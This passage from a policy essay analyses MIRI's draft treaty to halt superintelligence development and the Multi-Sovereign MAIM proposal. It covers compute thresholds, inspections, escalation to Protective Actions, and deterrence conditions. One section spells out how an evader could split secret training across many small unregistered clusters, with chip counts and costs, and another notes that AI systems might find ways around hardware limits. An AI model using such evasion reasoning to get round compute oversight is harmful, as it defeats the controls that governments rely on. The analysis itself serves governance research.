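| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Illegal |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ training operations is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as many, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

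Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The drafters chose this number to fit the training limits. They assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a run of F operations on n chips takes this many seconds:

F / (n × 10¹⁵)

The largest legal undeclared cluster, which has 16 chips, could complete a run at the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week. A run at the upper limit of 10²⁴ would take two years, which is impractical.

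Governments would have 120 days to bring all larger clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors would then monitor the chips continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The coalition would also track new chips from factory to data centre and could cap how many the world makes each year.

Since better methods could make up for fewer chips, the treaty would restrict research too. Companies could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases, but nobody could look for more efficient ways to train general-purpose systems. The drafters are counting on the small number of specialists to make this enforceable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and inspectors could interview them and keep track of their jobs. Members would offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project.

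### From suspicion to force

A member that suspects another of a violation must ask it for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection of the suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The procedure could take about a week if the Council decided quickly.

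When the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must try milder measures first. As soon as security permits, a state that attacks must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The other members, including the target, promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

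Under these rules, the target would know what it had done wrong, which it might not after anonymous sabotage. It could also end the attack by closing the project and letting the coalition confirm the closure.

Members could not normally sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members, which could also face Protective Actions. To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before leaving. The drafters say this goes beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties. They have in mind the case of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

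The Council would give most countries a judge separate from their accuser, but it would be much less useful between the United States and China. Challenge inspections require the consent of every Council member, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The same rule covers the Council's other active decisions, so either could presumably also block a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the drafters took the idea of challenge inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

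Members may also take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", without waiting for the Council. If China suspected the United States of a violation and the Council could not agree, China would have to judge the case and choose the response alone, as it would under MAIM. But it would have much better evidence, because both governments would receive everything the technical body learned and each would have inspectors in the other's data centres. A veto would also be a warning sign, though a government might use one to protect a military secret unrelated to AI.

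### Training spread over many small clusters

The limit of 16 H100s invites an obvious trick. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), posted on 9 April, a colleague of the drafters explains how it would work:

1. An evader secretly collects thousands of chips and splits them into groups, each small enough to escape registration.
2. Each group trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data.
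3. The groups combine what they have learned over the internet.

The original text already prohibited this, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. But inspectors who found one group would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny that they were part of a larger cluster. The drafters also counted chips as one cluster if the connection between them was faster than 25 gigabits a second, a speed available in few places other than data centres. They expected slower connections to make large training runs impractical.

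The MIRI researcher tested this with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks. As a result, MIRI added a memory limit. A group of chips must now also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The change affects chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Under the old rule, an evader could have put 48 chips with an H100's memory but a third of its speed in an unregistered group. The new rule allows 16. Memory also limits the size of the model a group can train alone. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion parameters. To train a larger model, the evader would have to split it between groups, which would then have to exchange data much more often.

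According to MIRI, the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and means an evader needs five times as many sites. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one might report it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends forensic accounting, since an evader has to hide the money as well as the chips.

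A cheat with smaller ambitions would be harder to catch. One group of 16 H100s needs two years to reach the upper training limit, so 24 groups would need about a month if they lost no efficiency by working apart. At half efficiency, it would take 48 groups to finish in the same time, and their chips would cost about $24 million. A government could easily hide that spending and might well be able to hide 48 small sites.

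The drafters do not expect a model of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods. But if secret research made training three times more efficient each year, after four years the same training run would be equivalent to one about 80 times larger using 2025 methods. The memory limit therefore protects well against a secret copy of today's largest projects, but much less well if the research ban fails.

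### The draft against Abecassis's conditions

Abecassis is one of the drafters, and the treaty addresses most of the faults that he found in MAIM. Measured against his seven conditions for deterrence, it does best on the red line:

| Condition | MIRI's draft treaty | Compared with MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavoidable red line | Mostly met while dangerous AI needs large training runs | Better |
| 2. Observable red line | Met for large sites; doubtful for small ones and for research | Better |
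| 3. Clear red line | Met for chips and training; less clear for research | Much better |
| 4. Credible capability | Mostly met for declared sites; doubtful for hidden ones | Better |
| 5. Credible will | Doubtful, above all against a nuclear power | Slightly better |
| 6. Sufficient cost | Uncertain, though members have more to lose | Somewhat better |
| 7. Responsiveness | Uncertain | Unchanged |

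The treaty helps a state stop a project mainly by putting the chips in fewer, known places, where inspectors can watch them and an attacker can disable them. But governments keep the chips, so one that openly defied the treaty could exceed its limits quickly. By the formula above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper training limit in less than three hours and finish a run a hundred times that size in about 12 days.

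A dispute procedure that takes a week would be too slow against a government that expelled the inspectors and started such a run. Other members would have to treat it as an emergency and act at once. Inspectors could make this less likely by allowing only slow connections between the chips, which let a data centre run existing models but make it hard to train new ones. The government would then have to rewire the data centre before it could start training, which would give its rivals more warning.

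The drafters considered having states scrap the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided a longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI services. That judgment depends on members using force quickly, which is the condition the treaty does least to meet.

An attack would be somewhat easier to order than under MAIM because the target would have broken a rule it had agreed to and promised not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the attacker would have to say when it would stop. But a country under attack might not keep that promise, and a country outside the treaty would never have made it. The low training limit would also make an attack harder to order, since a government might have to risk war over a training run smaller than ones that companies had completed openly in 2025. Most governments would probably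 try sanctions for as long as they could.

Hidden chips would be a problem for any such treaty. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for treaties and off switches, and treat detecting hidden capacity as the problem that decides whether enforcement works. The limits of detection that the MIRI drafters give roughly match the satellite evidence.

Progress in algorithms is a bigger problem, because it can let a project cross the red line without a large training run. The drafters point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. That equalled roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery might come with little warning. An approach to AI that needed few specialised chips could make most of the monitoring useless.

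A treaty's start date would matter too. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, governments might be able to build robust security features into chips if they spent two years on the problem. But if the treaty began when AI systems were already inventing new algorithms quickly, those systems might find ways around limits on connections and memory.

This objection has become more pressing since the drafters wrote. They focus on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control what people use it for, which is more intrusive. If Anthropic's 2026 figure for the share of research that Claude leads is even roughly right, a treaty signed now would need many of those controls from the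 start.

### Getting states to sign

China could adopt a policy of sabotage on its own, whereas MIRI's treaty requires both superpowers to accept limits on themselves. The drafters acknowledge that neither was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lists the drawbacks of signing: the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

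The drafters expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would not last. They think most other states would join if those two did, and the coalition could sanction states that refused. Members would gain security and could keep their AI chips under supervision. The prospect of losing these benefits would also help deter members from cheating. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

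The governments that fear superintelligence least are the least likely to consent to the treaty, and the drafters say they keep military force as a last resort partly for such cases. Governments that do fear superintelligence might still race to build it if they aren't sure the others have stopped, and the treaty can give them that assurance.

The drafters suggest reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and limited information sharing. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. The emergency channel announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage.

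In one early step, the two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids. This would conflict with MAIM, whose example escalation ladder includes attacks on power plants. A government that relied on sabotage would have to give up one of its options before it got any binding limits in return.

### Multi-Sovereign MAIM

Multi-Sovereign MAIM, a 2026 proposal, would make the threat of disruption a permanent part of an international institution. Most of the world's frontier computing power would move to a few secure sites under a new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would develop advanced AI there, and member states would use the results for approved purposes on computers the organisation monitors. MIRI's plan would instead stop frontier development, allow private companies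 to keep their data centres, and reserve force for violators.

The new regime would have several means of enforcement:

- The organisation could cut off a state's access to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.
- A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could together switch off computing facilities remotely, even if the organisation objected.
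- In extreme cases, a single state could attack a facility. The sites would be far from cities, as under MAIM.

The last two would also restrain the organisation itself, because the other members could still shut down its computers if one country or a group of officials captured it. MIRI's draft has nothing quite like this. The closest option MIRI mentions, but leaves out of the draft, would have the United States and China install kill switches in each other's large clusters.

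Requiring several states to agree before shutting down a project would prevent many mistakes. Suppose there are 30 members, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is dangerous. If any member could shut it down alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 96%. If nine had to agree, it would be about 0.2%. The real improvement would be smaller, because governments that share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes. A strong military power that lost the vote could still attack the project with missiles.

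It would be even harder to get the United States to agree to the off switch than to MIRI's treaty. The United States would have to hand over most of its frontier computing power and let a minority of other countries turn it off, while MIRI's draft would at least give the United States a veto.

The plan would overcome this resistance by threatening those who refuse. France, Britain and other European states would form a coalition, strengthen their nuclear forces, and announce in advance that they might act against countries that developed advanced AI outside a cooperative framework. They would keep the exact thresholds for acting vague. The plan draws on the essay *Coercive Cooperation*, whose premise is that strategic pressure can help states overcome barriers to a deal that benefits them all, without forcing concessions from anyone.

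The finished institution would have agreed rules and shared decisions, but during the campaign to create it, the European states would decide alone what counted as dangerous, much as China does in the usual account of MAIM. Their threats would therefore face the same objections about vague red lines and blackmail. The proposal's author thinks France would probably not act until AI had automated a substantial part of AI research. That is late, but the author thinks there would still be time, because even a country with human-level AI would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage.

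The author has circulated the proposal as a summary of a longer unfinished report and asked for criticism. Most questions so far have been about the coercion, and the author is still unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

The author cites the European Coal and Steel Community as evidence that states can build such a body quickly. France proposed it in May 1950 and its institutions were working by August 1952, which is fast for a treaty organisation. But its six members were not threatening to attack one another, and the largest military power of the time did not have to join.
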